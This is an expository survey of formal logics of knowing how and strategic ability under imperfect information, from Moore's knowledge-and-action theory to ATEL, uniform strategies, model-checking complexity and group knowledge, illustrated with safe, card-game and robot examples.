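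3. John knows that he is at the safe, and in each of those states dialling C opens it. So he knows that the action will succeed.
4. Both parts of the condition are met, so John can open the safe by dialling the combination.

If John doesn't know the combination, the argument fails at the first step, because he doesn't know which action "dial the combination" describes. He still meets the second part of the condition, because he knows that this action, whichever it is, will open the safe.

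An agent needs to know a safe's combination to open it because of the general condition on acting, not because of any rule about safes. Rapaport (2003) sets out the axioms for dialling from Moore's 1977 version. Under these axioms, an agent at a safe can dial a combination on it. The right combination opens the safe, a wrong one leaves a locked safe locked, and the agent knows afterwards whether the safe is open.

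The second step of the argument assumes that anyone who knows which combination to dial, and on which safe, knows what to do. That is reasonable for dialling but not for every action. A robot told to put block B on block C may know which blocks these are but not where they are. Moore handles this by defining the action in smaller steps: move the hand to the location of B, grasp, move the hand to the top of C, let go. Since the definition mentions locations, the robot has to know them to know which movements to make. Moore does not try to extend this analysis to skills such as playing the piano, which he treats as physical preconditions, like having a free hand.

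### Where rigid designators give the wrong answer

In practice, an agent cannot always act on a rigid designator. "The first ten digits of π" denotes the same digits in every possible world, so by Moore's formal test Schwarz's Cyril would know what to recite. This follows from Moore's idealising assumption that agents are logically omniscient, which he compares to the "frictionless case" in physics (*Knowledge Representation and Natural-Language Semantics*, 1985).

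In other cases the requirement is too strong. A robot that sees a block directly in front of it can pick the block up without knowing which block it is or where in the building it is. "The block in front of me" denotes different blocks in different states, so it is not a rigid designator, but the robot can act on it because reaching forward is the same movement whichever block is there. Aloni's methods of identification help here because they allow a cover by position relative to the robot. The description has to settle which movements the agent should make, but it can leave much else about the world open.

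### Plans that find something out on the way

Suppose John doesn't know the combination to a safe, but he knows it is written on a piece of paper on the desk. He can't yet name the combination, so he can't describe his final action in executable terms. He can still open the safe by reading the paper and then dialling the combination.

Moore (1985), in *A Formal Theory Of Knowledge and Action*, says that an agent with incomplete knowledge has to consider whether it has the information its plan requires, and how it could obtain whatever is missing. It would be too strict to require the agent to know every action at the start. In his 1980 theory, Moore requires only that the agent know what to do first, and know that at each later step it will know what to do next. For a plan with two steps, d₁ followed by d₂, the rule is:

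The agent can achieve the goal by doing d₁ and then d₂ if, by doing d₁, it can bring about a situation in which it can achieve the goal by doing d₂.

The word "can" occurs twice, and both uses require knowledge. The agent must know now that the first step will leave it able to take the second.

If there are only two possible codes, John starts out unable to distinguish two states. In one, the code is 0 and 0 is written on the paper, and in the other, the code is 1 and 1 is written on the paper. Reading the paper is the same action in both states, so he knows how to start. Once he has read it, he can tell which state he is in, so he knows *de re* which code to type. This is true in both states, so he knows before he reads the paper that he will be able to open the safe afterwards.

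John therefore knows a winning strategy *de re* from the beginning: read the paper, then type 0 if it shows 0 and 1 if it shows 1. Unlike "type the right code", this strategy is uniform, because John can tell the two states apart by the time he has to choose between 0 and 1.

Several things have to be in place for the plan to work:

- *John knows which paper to read.* If he knows only that the banker wrote the combination down somewhere, he has the same problem one step earlier. There is a piece of paper that he should read, but he doesn't know which.
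- *The paper gives the combination in a form he can use.* A note saying "same as last year" may be true and still not help him. In Moore's example, what is written on the paper is a standard name of the combination, such as its digits.
- *John knows in advance that reading it will help.* Suppose that, without his knowing, a colleague is about to telephone him with the combination. He will soon be able to open the safe, but at present he has no plan for opening it.
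- *He will still know what he knows now.* If the next step depends on two facts, and John already knows one and is about to find out the other, he has to be able to work out that he will then know both. Moore derives this from the principle that anyone who knows something knows that they know it, together with John's knowledge of how finding out the second fact affects the first. An agent that may forget the combination on the way to the safe needs a different plan, such as taking the paper along.

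For a plan of the form "if P, do a; otherwise, do b", Moore's 1980 rule requires the agent to know whether P is true when it reaches the choice, and to be able to achieve the goal by doing the corresponding action. A plan to repeat an action while P is true requires the same knowledge before every repetition. In 1980 Moore had to state the requirement for conditional plans as a separate rule, but his 1985 version treats a complex plan as a description of a sequence of actions, so the requirement follows from the agent's need to know which sequence the plan describes. That sequence depends on whether P is true only if a and b are different actions. If they are the same, the agent doesn't need to know whether P is true, although the 1980 rule would still require it.

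Reading the combination gives John the fact he needs directly. A test gives an agent a fact that it then has to use to infer another. In Moore's example, a chemist dips litmus paper into a solution to find out whether it is acid or alkaline. The chemist sees only the colour of the paper. To learn about the solution, the chemist has to know

- what colour the paper is,
- that somebody has just dipped it in this solution, and
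- how the colour depends on whether the solution is acid.

Someone who finds a piece of red litmus paper on a table can't tell whether a solution is acid without knowing that the paper was dipped in it and that red means acid. Moore wanted a reasoner to be able to work out for itself which actions can serve as tests. A programmer who lists "the agent now knows whether the solution is acid" among the effects of dipping the paper has already done that work for the reasoner.

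### Fixed plans and branching plans

A doctor knows that a patient has one of two illnesses, A or B, but can't tell which. Drug *a* cures illness A and drug *b* cures illness B. Each drug is fatal to a patient with the other illness, so the doctor can't try one and then the other. The doctor knows how to cure each illness. Does the doctor know how to cure this patient?

Yanjing Wang's logic of knowing how, introduced in 2015, gives a precise reason for answering no. It has a formula Kh(ψ, φ), meaning that the agent knows how to achieve φ given ψ. The formula is true if

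there is a finite sequence of actions such that, from *every* state where ψ is true, the agent can carry out the whole sequence and will always end in a state where φ is true.

If an action has several possible outcomes, the next action on the list must be possible after each of them. As in *de re* knowledge, the quantifier over plans comes before the quantifier over starting states, so a single plan must work from all of those states. The condition ψ describes what the agent may assume about its starting state. The know-how doesn't guarantee that ψ is true, so to use it on a given occasion the agent must also know that ψ holds.

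For the doctor, Kh(A, cured) and Kh(B, cured) are both true, since giving drug *a* works from every state with illness A and giving drug *b* works from every state with illness B. But Kh(A or B, cured) is false, because no single sequence works from both kinds of state. Know-how differs here from ordinary "if" statements, where "if A, then recovery" and "if B, then recovery" together imply "if A or B, then recovery". If the drugs were harmless when given for the wrong illness, "give *a*, then give *b*" would be a single plan that cured everyone, and Kh(A or B, cured) would be true.

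Now suppose that a blood test becomes available which turns red for illness A and blue for illness B. The doctor can perform it and work out the illness from the colour, much as the chemist uses litmus paper. Kh(A or B, cured) is still false, because Wang's plans are fixed lists of actions, in which later actions can't depend on the test result. "Test, then give *a*" kills a patient with illness B, and "test, then give *b*" kills a patient with illness A.

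The logic of Fervari and colleagues allows plans to branch. In their allergy example, "test, give *a* if it is red, give *b* if it is blue" counts as a single strategy, which cures the patient in both cases.

| The doctor's situation | A fixed plan works | A branching plan works |
|---|---|---|
| Can't tell A from B, no test | no | no |
| Can't tell A from B, test available | no | yes |
| Already knows which illness it is | yes | yes |

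Fervari and colleagues' logic also contains the law Kh Kh φ → Kh φ. Under this law, if you know how to come to know how to achieve φ, you already know how to achieve φ. This is very close to Moore's rule for plans with two steps. The doctor knows how to find out how to cure the patient, by running the test, and so already knows how to cure the patient.

Branching plans are the better model for an agent that can observe what happens and react, as most agents can. Fixed plans suit an agent that can't, such as a robot without sensors, or a patient at home who has to follow a written prescription and can't test anything. A doctor may therefore know how to cure a patient in person but be unable to write a prescription that is sure to work.

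Later logics change other parts of Wang's definition. Yanjun Li and Wang added a condition that must stay true throughout the plan, for example that the patient stays conscious while the doctor carries out the cure. Li also studied a weaker notion, in which a plan may stop early as long as the goal is true wherever it stops. Under Wang's original definition, an agent that knows how to get from p to q and from q to r also knows how to get from p to r, by doing one list of actions after the other. This can fail under the weaker notion, because if the first list stops early, the agent never starts the second.

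Wang also assumes that the agent knows what its actions do. If a list of actions works from every state where ψ is true, the agent automatically counts as knowing how. Carlos Areces and colleagues removed this assumption in 2021 by grouping plans that the agent can't tell apart and requiring every plan in some group to succeed. Suppose the doctor has correctly diagnosed illness A but has two unlabelled bottles, one with drug *a* and one with drug *b*. Using one particular bottle would cure the patient, so on Wang's definition the doctor knows how to cure the patient. On the later definition, the doctor doesn't know how if they can't tell the plans of using each bottle apart.

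## Testing a strategy against the situations the agent cannot tell apart

Once every plan on the list is one that the agent can carry out, a mechanical check shows whether the agent knows a winning one. The check starts from a complete description of the problem and has five steps:

1. List the states, the actions each agent can take in each state, and the state that each combination of actions leads to.
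2. Link the states that the agent can't tell apart. Linked states have to offer the agent the same actions, because otherwise it could tell them apart by looking at its options.
3. List the uniform strategies. Each of them assigns one action to each set of linked states.
4. Check each uniform strategy from the actual state. Does it reach the goal whatever the other agents do?
5. Check each uniform strategy from every state linked to the actual one too.

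If a strategy passes step 4, the agent has a winning strategy that it could follow. If the same strategy also passes step 5, the agent knows *de re* that it wins. For *de dicto* knowledge, it is enough that each linked state has a winning strategy, even if the strategies differ between states. In chess no two positions look the same, so each state is linked only to itself, and steps 4 and 5 always give the same result.

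### The banker and the robber

The earlier table for the two-code safe started after the banker had chosen a code. Jamroga and Ågotnes's full model also includes the moment before, and has five states. In "start", the banker sets the code to 0 or 1 while the robber waits. This leads to "code 0" or "code 1", which look the same to the robber and where he must type 0 or 1. After that, either the safe is open or he is in jail. The robber has two options in each of two states and no choice in the others, so he can behave in four ways.

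| What the robber types | Uniform? | From "start" | From "code 0" | From "code 1" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 in both states | yes | depends on the banker | safe opens | jail |
| 1 in both states | yes | depends on the banker | jail | safe opens |
| The right code in each state | no | safe opens | safe opens | safe opens |
| The wrong code in each state | no | jail | jail | jail |

Suppose the banker has set the code to 0. Step 3 removes the last two rows. Typing 0 passes step 4 because it opens the safe from "code 0", but it fails step 5 because it leads to jail from "code 1". Typing 1 fails step 4. The robber therefore has a winning strategy but, as in the earlier table, knows only *de dicto* that he has one.

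### Why ATEL says that the robber can open the safe

Logicians often express such claims in alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), which Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman introduced in 1997 for systems whose parts act independently, such as computer networks. Its main formula is ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ, which means that the agents in group A have strategies that together make φ true whatever the other agents do. In φ, X means "in the next state", F means "now or at some later time", and G means "from now on". The claim that the robber can open the safe is written ⟨⟨robber⟩⟩F open.

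ATL assumes that every agent sees the whole state. In 2002, Wiebe van der Hoek and Michael Wooldridge added the knowledge operator K to cover agents that see only part of it, and called the result alternating-time temporal epistemic logic (ATEL). But they kept ATL's notion of a strategy, which is any function from states to actions. "Type the right code in each state" is such a function, so in ATEL ⟨⟨robber⟩⟩F open is true at "start", although the robber will never learn the code. Even K⟨⟨robber⟩⟩F open is true, because the same function wins from every state the robber considers possible.

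Jamroga's *Some Remarks on Alternating Temporal Epistemic Logic* (2003) shows this fault with a card game. The pack has an ace, a king and a queen. The ace beats the king, the king beats the queen, and the queen beats the ace. Two players get one card each, and the first player may then keep his card or trade it for the one left over. If he has the ace, he should keep it against the king and trade it against the queen. With any hand, exactly one of the two moves wins, and which one depends on his opponent's card, which he can't see. Yet in ATEL he can force a win even before the deal.

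Jamroga's remedy was to count only uniform strategies. The original version of ATEL could not express this condition, because it identified an action with its outcome. Trading the ace loses in one state and wins in the other, so it counted as two different actions, although the player does the same thing in both states. Jamroga therefore gave the actions names, so that two moves with the same name are the same action from the player's point of view.

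With this restriction, ⟨⟨robber⟩⟩F open is correctly false at "start". But it becomes true once the banker has set the code to 0, because typing 0 is uniform and wins from the actual state. The robber also knows that some uniform strategy wins, so K⟨⟨robber⟩⟩F open is true too. Neither formula requires him to know which strategy wins. Jamroga himself called the restriction "far from being perfect".

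### Gaining a strategy by waiting

The repaired logic also has an odd consequence. At "start", both of these formulas are true:

- ¬⟨⟨robber⟩⟩F open: the robber has no uniform strategy that opens the safe.
- ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩X ⟨⟨robber⟩⟩F open: whatever anybody does, in the next state he will have one.

The symbol ∅ stands for the empty group, so ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ means that something happens without anyone having to bring it about. As Jamroga and Ågotnes put it, the robber can wait a moment and "magically" get a strategy. He knows beforehand that this will happen.

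The banker's choice gives the robber nothing he can use. At "start", a single uniform strategy has to succeed against both codes the banker might choose. Once the banker has chosen, step 4 tests the strategy against only the chosen code, even though the robber can't rule out the other. Step 5 tests it against both codes, and no strategy passes, either before or after the banker's choice. A claim that somebody "will be able to" do something may therefore mean only that the facts will be settled by then, even if the person never finds out what they are.

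Pierre-Yves Schobbens solved the problem by building step 5 into the meaning of ⟨⟨A⟩⟩. In his logic, ⟨⟨robber⟩⟩F open is true only if one uniform strategy wins from every state linked to the actual one. The formula then expresses *de re* knowledge without K, but the weaker kinds of ability are harder to express. Jamroga and Ågotnes wanted to express both, so they evaluate formulas in sets of states. ⟨⟨robber⟩⟩F open is true in a set if a single strategy wins from every state in it. Their operator for "constructive knowledge" applies the formula to the whole set of linked states, whereas the ordinary K checks each state separately. The name refers to the constructivist view in mathematics that proving something exists requires producing it.

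### Four levels of ability in one card game

Jamroga's card game can illustrate all four levels of ability if we also play it with the ordinary ranking, in which the ace beats both other cards. The table shows the first player's situation.

| Situation | Some behaviour wins | A uniform strategy wins | He knows that one does | He knows which |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ranking, he has the king and the opponent the ace | no | no | no | no |
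| Queen beats ace, before the deal | yes | no | no | no |
| Ordinary ranking, he has the king and the opponent the queen | yes | yes | no | no |
| Queen beats ace, he has the ace and the opponent the king | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Ordinary ranking, he has the ace | yes | yes | yes | yes |

In the second row, the winning behaviour is "keep or trade, whichever is right for this deal". He can't follow it, because it requires different moves for hands that look the same to him. In the third row, keeping the king wins, but he doesn't know that he can win, because for all he knows the opponent has the ace, and then he would lose whatever he did. In the fourth row, he knows that he can win, since keeping the ace beats the king and trading it beats the queen, but he doesn't know which move he needs. In the last row, keeping the ace wins against both cards.

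A player at a higher level doesn't always do better. The player in the third row doesn't know that he can win, but keeping the king wins in every state where any move wins, so he can play as well as someone who sees both hands. Similarly, Dotty could leave the room just by trying the door she believed was locked. The player in the fourth row knows that he can win but may still choose the wrong move. So if an agent lacks *de re* knowledge, it is worth checking whether one of its strategies wins whenever any does.

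### Formulas that mention strategies

ATL has no symbol for a particular strategy, because "there is a strategy" is part of the meaning of ⟨⟨A⟩⟩. Strategy Logic, which Krishnendu Chatterjee, Henzinger and Nir Piterman introduced, has variables for strategies, and Belardinelli added knowledge to it to get Epistemic Strategy Logic. For his guessing game, in which A hides a 0 or a 1 and B wins by picking the other number, the two kinds of knowledge are:

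- *De dicto:* ∀x_A X K_B ∃y_B X win_B
- *De re:* ∀x_A X ∃y_B K_B X win_B

The first formula means that whatever strategy x_A player A uses, in the next state B knows that there is a strategy y_B that makes B win one step later. In the second formula, "there is a strategy" comes before "B knows". According to Belardinelli, only the first formula is true of the game.

Under the definitions in his paper, however, the second formula is also true, because a strategy may depend on the full state of the game, including the number A has hidden. "Pick 1 if A picked 0, and pick 0 if A picked 1" counts as a single strategy for B, and it wins in both of the states that B can't tell apart. This repeats ATEL's mistake, since the quantifier also ranges over non-uniform strategies.

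Knight and Maubert (2019), in *Dealing with imperfect information in Strategy Logic*, write that condition into the formula. For a single agent, and in simplified notation, their three versions of "the agent can win" are:

- ∃s (uniform(s) ∧ win(s)): a uniform strategy wins.
- K ∃s (uniform(s) ∧ win(s)): the agent knows that one does.
- ∃s K (uniform(s) ∧ win(s)): the agent knows which.

These are the second, third and fourth levels of ability. Knight and Maubert require a strategy to be uniform only in situations that can come up while the agent follows it, so it doesn't matter what the robber would do in a vault he will never enter.

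A uniform strategy is also easy to recognise when it is written as a list of rules, which is how people usually pass strategies on. Duijf and Broersen (2016), in *Representing Strategies*, point out that the conditions in such rules must be able to refer to knowledge. The robber can follow the rule "If you know that the code is 0, type 0" but not "If the code is 0, type 0", and he also needs a rule for when he doesn't know the code.

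### Seeing to it that the light is on

Philosophers of action developed a different logic for such questions, called stit, short for "seeing to it that". ATL's ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ combines two ideas, that A could do something and that it works whatever the others do. Stit has a separate operator for each. ◇φ means that φ is true in some way things could go from here, and Stit φ means that the agent's current choice ensures φ.

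Herzig and Troquard (2006), in *Knowing How to Play*, add an operator Kstit φ, which means that the agent knows that its present choice ensures φ. To check it, one imagines the agent making the same type of choice in every linked state, and φ has to come true in all of them. Their example is a blind person in a room with a lamp, who can flip the switch or do nothing but doesn't know whether the light is on. The two kinds of knowledge are then:

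- *De dicto:* K ◇ Stit X light. The person knows that they have a choice that ensures that the light will be on.
- *De re:* ◇ Kstit X light. The person has a choice that they would know to ensure it.

If the light is off, flipping the switch turns it on, and if it is on, doing nothing keeps it on, so the first formula is true. The second is false because each choice leaves the light off in one of the two states. Herzig and Troquard then let the person touch the bulb to learn whether the light is on. "Touch the bulb, then flip the switch if the light is off and do nothing if it is on" is a uniform strategy, and the person knows *de re* that it works.

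Stit can also describe what somebody is actually doing, whereas ATL describes only what they could do. If the light is off and the blind person happens to flip the switch, they are making sure that the light will be on without knowing it, so Stit X light is true and Kstit X light is false.

### When success only has to be likely

All of these definitions require a strategy to win for certain. *Strategic Abilities of Forgetful Agents in Stochastic Environments* (Belardinelli, Jamroga and colleagues, 2023) studies a version of ATL with a probability threshold d. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩^{≥d} φ means that the agents in A have a strategy that makes φ true with probability at least d, whatever the other agents do. It covers cases where chance partly decides the outcome, such as whether a candidate gets a job when the hiring committee disagrees.

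Their formula tests a strategy only from the actual state, as in step 4. On that test the robber can open the five-digit safe with probability 1, because "type 23087" happens to be right. For *de re* knowledge, the same strategy has to reach the threshold in every linked state:

∃s K (s wins with probability at least d).

Suppose the person at the safe types a random code, with every code equally likely. In each of the 100,000 states, this opens the safe with probability 1 in 100,000, so the person knows *de re* a strategy that succeeds with that chance. No strategy guarantees a higher chance, because the probabilities of typing each code add up to at most 1. At least one of the 100,000 codes is therefore typed with probability 1 in 100,000 or less, and that code may be the right one. With only two codes, tossing a coin guarantees a chance of one half.

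"Type 23087" is worse by this standard. It succeeds with probability 1 in one state and 0 in all the others, so its guaranteed chance of success is 0. Someone who thinks all codes are equally likely would give it a 1 in 100,000 chance, but that figure depends on their opinion about the codes. A banker who finds out that the robber always types 23087 can pick another code, whereas no code is safer than any other against random typing. Belardinelli and colleagues likewise attach probabilities to what happens next but not to the linked states.

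Once there is a threshold for how likely success has to be, ability comes in degrees, and whether the person can open the safe depends on where the threshold is set. A chance of 1 in 100,000 is useless to most robbers, but the bank might still care about it if robbers could try many times without going to jail.

### What the check costs

For agents that see the whole state, a computer can do the check quickly by working backwards. It starts with the set of states where the goal is true, adds every state from which the agents can force the next state to be in the set, and repeats this until there are no more states to add. The time this takes is proportional to the number of transitions between states multiplied by the length of the formula. The problem is PTIME-complete, meaning it is solvable in polynomial time and as hard as any problem that is.

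For the robber, this method gives ATEL's wrong answer. It adds "code 0" because he could type 0 there, and "code 1" because he could type 1 there. Then it adds "start", because every choice by the banker leads to one of these two. Each step is right on its own, but together they require him to type different codes in states that look the same to him. *Pretty Good Strategies and Where to Find Them* (2023) notes that simple algorithms that work one step at a time are not available for this kind of ability.

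A program may have to search through whole uniform strategies instead. If an agent has two actions in each of 50 sets of linked states, it has 2⁵⁰ uniform strategies, about a million billion. Finding one that works is the slow part, since checking a given strategy only requires examining the other agents' moves. For memoryless strategies, which depend only on what the agent can see now, the problem is Δ₂ᴾ-complete. A fast algorithm could solve any problem in Δ₂ᴾ if it got instant answers to questions of the form "is there a solution that passes this quick test?" Nobody knows a fast algorithm for this problem that works without such help.

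A check that takes little computation can rule out some claims first. *Fixpoint Approximation of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* (2016) explains that one can begin by looking for a winning strategy for an agent that sees everything. If even that agent can't win, no uniform strategy wins either. If it can, as in the robber's case, the question is still open.

Checking statements about which actions an agent would need is still Δ₂ᴾ-complete. In an example from *I Would If I Could* (Galimullin, Grosinger and Mittelmann, 2026), two robots look after an elderly man called Bob, and the drawer with his medicine is stuck. One robot can't open it alone, and the other lacks the action of opening drawers. The robots know that they can't deliver the medicine, but that they could if the second robot acquired that action.

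These results measure complexity against the number of states, which can be misleading because a system with n on/off variables has a short description but may have 2ⁿ states. *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems* (He, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2026) measures it against the length of the description. By that measure, the problem for memoryless strategies is complete for a much harder class, P^NEXP, in which the instant answers are to questions about exponentially large solutions. This corrects an earlier result that placed the problem in a different class.

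He and colleagues also compare testing from the actual state with testing from every linked state. When a group must reach its goal in one step, testing from the actual state needs only polynomial memory. Testing from every linked state is P^NEXP-complete, which researchers believe is much harder. In this setting, checking whether a group knows a winning strategy probably takes far more computation than checking whether it has one.

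### Agents that remember

A memoryless strategy is a poor model of John, who reads the combination on a piece of paper and then walks over to the safe, because such a strategy can't use the combination once the paper is out of sight. An agent with perfect recall can base its actions on everything it has observed so far. Its strategies assign actions to histories instead of states, and a uniform strategy prescribes the same action after any two histories that look the same to the agent.

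If play can go on for ever, there are infinitely many histories, so a program can't list all the strategies. For a team the problem is undecidable, which means no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. Researchers had cited this result for years on the basis of unpublished work before Dima and Ţiplea (2011) published a formal proof in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable*.

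Any Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, can be turned into a three-player game. Players 1 and 2 form a team that must avoid an error state forever. Player 3's choices determine which part of the tape a history represents. Each team member can see only whether one particular signal is on, so histories for neighbouring parts of the tape can look the same to one of them.

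If player 1 can't tell the history for one cell of the tape from the history for the gap next to it, she has to act the same way in both. If player 2 can't tell the history for that gap from the one for the next cell, he has to act the same way in those two. These constraints pass information from cell to cell, and the team can avoid the error state only by imitating the machine exactly, step by step. It can do this forever if and only if the machine never halts. An algorithm that could always determine whether the team has a winning strategy could therefore determine whether any given machine halts, which no algorithm can do. Dima and Ţiplea add that the proof works for both *de dicto* and *de re* strategies.

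Checking is easier for a single agent with perfect recall, unless the threshold is a probability, in which case the problem is undecidable in general, according to Belardinelli and colleagues. For memoryless strategies that don't use randomness, the problem remains Δ₂ᴾ-complete when probabilities are added. That result doesn't cover typing a random code, because that strategy is randomised.

Undecidability doesn't prevent anyone from settling a particular case, and several restrictions make the general problem decidable again:

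- *Limited memory.* *Alternating-time temporal logic with finite-memory strategies* (2013) shows that if there is a fixed limit on how much the agents can remember, the problem is in the same complexity class as for memoryless strategies. If their memory has to be finite but can be of any size, it is undecidable again.
- *A resource that runs out.* In *Resource Logics with a Diminishing Resource* (2018), the agents use up a resource as they act. The problem is decidable even with perfect recall and with the requirement that a strategy win from every linked starting state.
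- *Actions that everyone sees.* Maubert, Murano and colleagues (2020) allow goals that mention knowledge, such as drones always knowing which zones are safe. If all actions are public, the problem is solvable in doubly exponential time. If the only actions are public announcements, a polynomial amount of memory is enough for a somewhat narrower range of goals.
- *Information in layers.* The problem is also decidable if one can line up the agents so that each sees at least as much as the one before. The proof by Dima and Ţiplea doesn't apply to such a team, because it needs two players who each see something that the other doesn't. *On Hyperproperty Verification, Quantifier Alternations, and Games under Partial Information* (2025) uses games of this kind to check properties that compare several runs of a program.

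When information comes in layers and the goal mentions knowledge, the answer also depends on what the agents know about each other's strategies. In the setting of *Reasoning about Knowledge and Strategies under Hierarchical Information* (Maubert and Murano, 2018), finding strategies for such a team is undecidable if the agents know which strategies the others are following, and decidable if they know only their own. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (2025) shows that checking statements about what agents know of each other's strategies is decidable in its logic. It is an open question whether this is still true when the statements can also say that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

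## Deciding who in a group must know the plan

A joint strategy gives each member of a team a part to play, and a team can have a winning one that no member can identify. Jamroga and Ågotnes explore this by replacing the robber at the safe with a gang. If the robbers can talk before they go in, they only need to be able to identify a winning plan by pooling what they know. If they have to coordinate during the robbery without talking, each robber must be able to identify the same plan alone. He should also know that the others can identify it, that they know he can, and so on. Jamroga and Ågotnes conclude that no single notion of group knowledge covers every case.

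Logicians use three:

- *Distributed knowledge:* the members would know the statement if they pooled their information. It is true in every state that no member can rule out.
- *Mutual knowledge:* every member knows the statement. It is true in every state that at least one member can't rule out.
- *Common knowledge:* everyone knows the statement, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. It is true in every state at the end of a chain that starts from the actual state, where some member can't tell each state from the one before.

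Each definition covers at least as many states as the one above it, so common knowledge implies mutual knowledge, which implies distributed knowledge. A group knows a winning strategy *de re* in one of these senses if a single joint strategy wins in every state its definition covers. Each member's part must be uniform, so it can depend only on what that member can see.

Distributed knowledge is the right test for a group that can pool its information beforehand. Naumov and Tao give the example of a panel of experts asked to develop a strategy. They also point out that when the members of a political faction meet and tell each other everything, their distributed knowledge becomes common knowledge. Mutual knowledge suits people who are out of contact but already have a plan, such as soldiers with sealed orders, if each needs only to be sure that the orders will work. It is not enough if a soldier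 might desert because he suspects another doubts the orders.

A group that coordinates as it acts needs common knowledge of the plan, which can be hard to get. Naumov and Tao mention the Two Generals' Problem, in which two generals must attack together but the enemy may capture any messenger. The general who sends the last message never knows whether it arrived, so no number of confirmations makes the plan common knowledge.

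Even common knowledge doesn't settle what to do if several plans work. Ghaderi, Levesque and Lespérance point out in *A Logical Theory of Coordination and Joint Ability* that the members may choose parts from different plans that don't fit together. Suppose a vault opens if two robbers push their levers both up or both down. They may have common knowledge that both plans work and still push in opposite directions. Jamroga's remedy, in *Logical Methods for Specification and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems* (2015), is for the agents to agree at the start on a ranking of all their joint strategies and always use the highest-ranked one that works. If they have common knowledge of which strategies work, they don't need to talk again.

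### The gambling robots

Jamroga and Ågotnes illustrate the differences with a team version of the earlier card game with an ace, a king and a queen. Two robots, a and b, each see only their own card, and a can keep its card or swap it for the leftover card. At the same time, b can keep the ordinary ranking or switch to the one in which the queen beats the ace. The team wins if a ends with the better card.

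| a's card | b's card | What wins | Does a know a winning plan? | Does b know one? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ace | king | a keeps its card | yes | yes |
| ace | queen | anything, unless a keeps and b changes the ranking | yes | yes |
| king | queen | anything, unless a exchanges and b changes the ranking | yes | yes |
| king | ace | a exchanges and b changes the ranking | yes | yes |
| queen | ace | a keeps and b changes the ranking | no | yes |
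| queen | king | a exchanges its card | no | yes |

Every deal has a winning combination of moves, so once the robots have their cards, it is common knowledge that they can win. But no joint strategy wins in all six deals, because a would have to keep the queen against an ace and exchange it against a king. The best plans they can agree on in advance win in five. In one such plan, a keeps an ace and exchanges anything else, and b changes the ranking only if it has the ace. This plan loses only when a has the queen and b has the ace.

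Now suppose that a has the ace and b has the queen, and consider the plan "a keeps its card and b does nothing". Robot a can't tell whether b has the king or the queen, but the plan wins either way. Robot b can't tell whether a has the ace or the king, but again the plan wins either way. So both robots know that the plan wins.

The robots do not have common knowledge of this plan or any other. For all a knows, b might have the king. If b had the king, then for all b knew, a might have the queen. If a had the queen, then for all a knew, b might have the ace. This chain leads from the actual deal to both of the deals in which a has the queen, and no plan wins in both. The robots don't need common knowledge in the actual deal, though, because b has the queen and knows that it can win by doing nothing, whatever a does.

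If robot a has the queen and robot b has the ace, a no longer knows a winning plan, since it can't tell whether b has the ace or the king. But b knows that a has either the king or the queen, and can name a plan that wins in either case: a exchanges a king but keeps a queen, and b changes the ranking. Robot a can follow this plan because it can see its own card. The team can therefore find a winning plan by pooling what the robots know, or by letting b decide. The same is true when a has the queen and b has the king, since b then knows that a should exchange a queen but keep an ace.

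Jamroga and Ågotnes give the deal with a's ace and b's king as the one that requires pooling or a boss. This appears to be a slip, because by their rules both robots know a winning plan there, in which a keeps an ace and exchanges a queen, and b never changes the ranking. Jamroga (2006), in *On the Relationship between Playing Rationally and Knowing how to Play*, uses the deal with a's queen and b's king instead. b's two moves have the opposite effects in his version, but the robots still have common knowledge that they can win and can identify a winning strategy as a team only if they share what they know.

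### One strategy for a whole set of states

Jamroga and Ågotnes's constructive knowledge, which requires a single strategy to win from a whole set of states, extends to groups. The letters D, E and C stand for ordinary distributed, mutual and common knowledge, and 𝔻, 𝔼 and ℂ for the constructive versions. For the two robots, the contrast looks like this:

- *De dicto:* E⟨⟨a,b⟩⟩X win. In each deal that at least one robot can't rule out, some joint strategy wins.
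- *De re:* 𝔼⟨⟨a,b⟩⟩X win. A single joint strategy wins in all of those deals.

When a has the queen and b has the ace, there are three such deals: the actual one, the one where b has the king instead, and the one where a has the king instead. The first formula is true, but the second is false because a can't both keep and exchange a queen. The formula 𝔻⟨⟨a,b⟩⟩X win is true because the robots' pooled information rules out every deal except the actual one. The formula 𝕂_b⟨⟨a,b⟩⟩X win, where 𝕂_b is constructive knowledge for b alone, is also true because b can name a winning plan for both robots.

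Formulas that combine the two kinds of operator can describe what one agent knows about another's plan. In this deal, K_a 𝕂_b⟨⟨a,b⟩⟩X win is true because robot a can work out that b knows a winning plan, whichever of the two other cards b has. Robot a therefore knows that it could ask b for a plan. But 𝕂_a 𝕂_b⟨⟨a,b⟩⟩X win is false because a cannot identify a plan that b knows to win.

Constructive "knowledge" of a negated statement doesn't always imply that the statement is true. In a set of states, ¬⟨⟨robber⟩⟩F open means only that no single strategy opens the safe from all of them. So 𝕂¬⟨⟨robber⟩⟩F open is true for the robber who can't tell code 0 from code 1, even though he has a strategy that opens the safe from the actual state. According to Jamroga, constructive knowledge does imply truth when the statement is simply that some group has a strategy.

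A true formula with 𝔻 also doesn't guarantee that the agents can pool their information. The robots have no move for showing each other their cards. Jamroga takes such a formula to mean that the group has the potential to find the plan, so it may be worth designing a way for its members to communicate.

### When outsiders know the plan

The people who know the plan need not be the people who carry it out. In another example from Jamroga and Ågotnes, a company wants to start production, either independently or as a subcontractor. The market moves from a bad period to one good for small and medium firms, then to an oligopoly, then back to a bad period. The company's managers can't tell these periods apart, so they consult two experts.

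| Market | What succeeds | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | nothing yet | can't tell it from the period for smaller firms | recognises it |
| Good for smaller firms | producing independently | can't tell it from the bad period | can't tell it from the oligopoly |
| Oligopoly | subcontracting | recognises it | can't tell it from the period for smaller firms |

When the market is good for smaller firms, neither expert alone can recommend a plan that is sure to succeed. Together they can, since the first rules out an oligopoly and the second rules out a bad market. The formula 𝔻_{1,2}⟨⟨company⟩⟩F success is then true. The subscript lists those who must identify the strategy, and the brackets list those who must carry it out.

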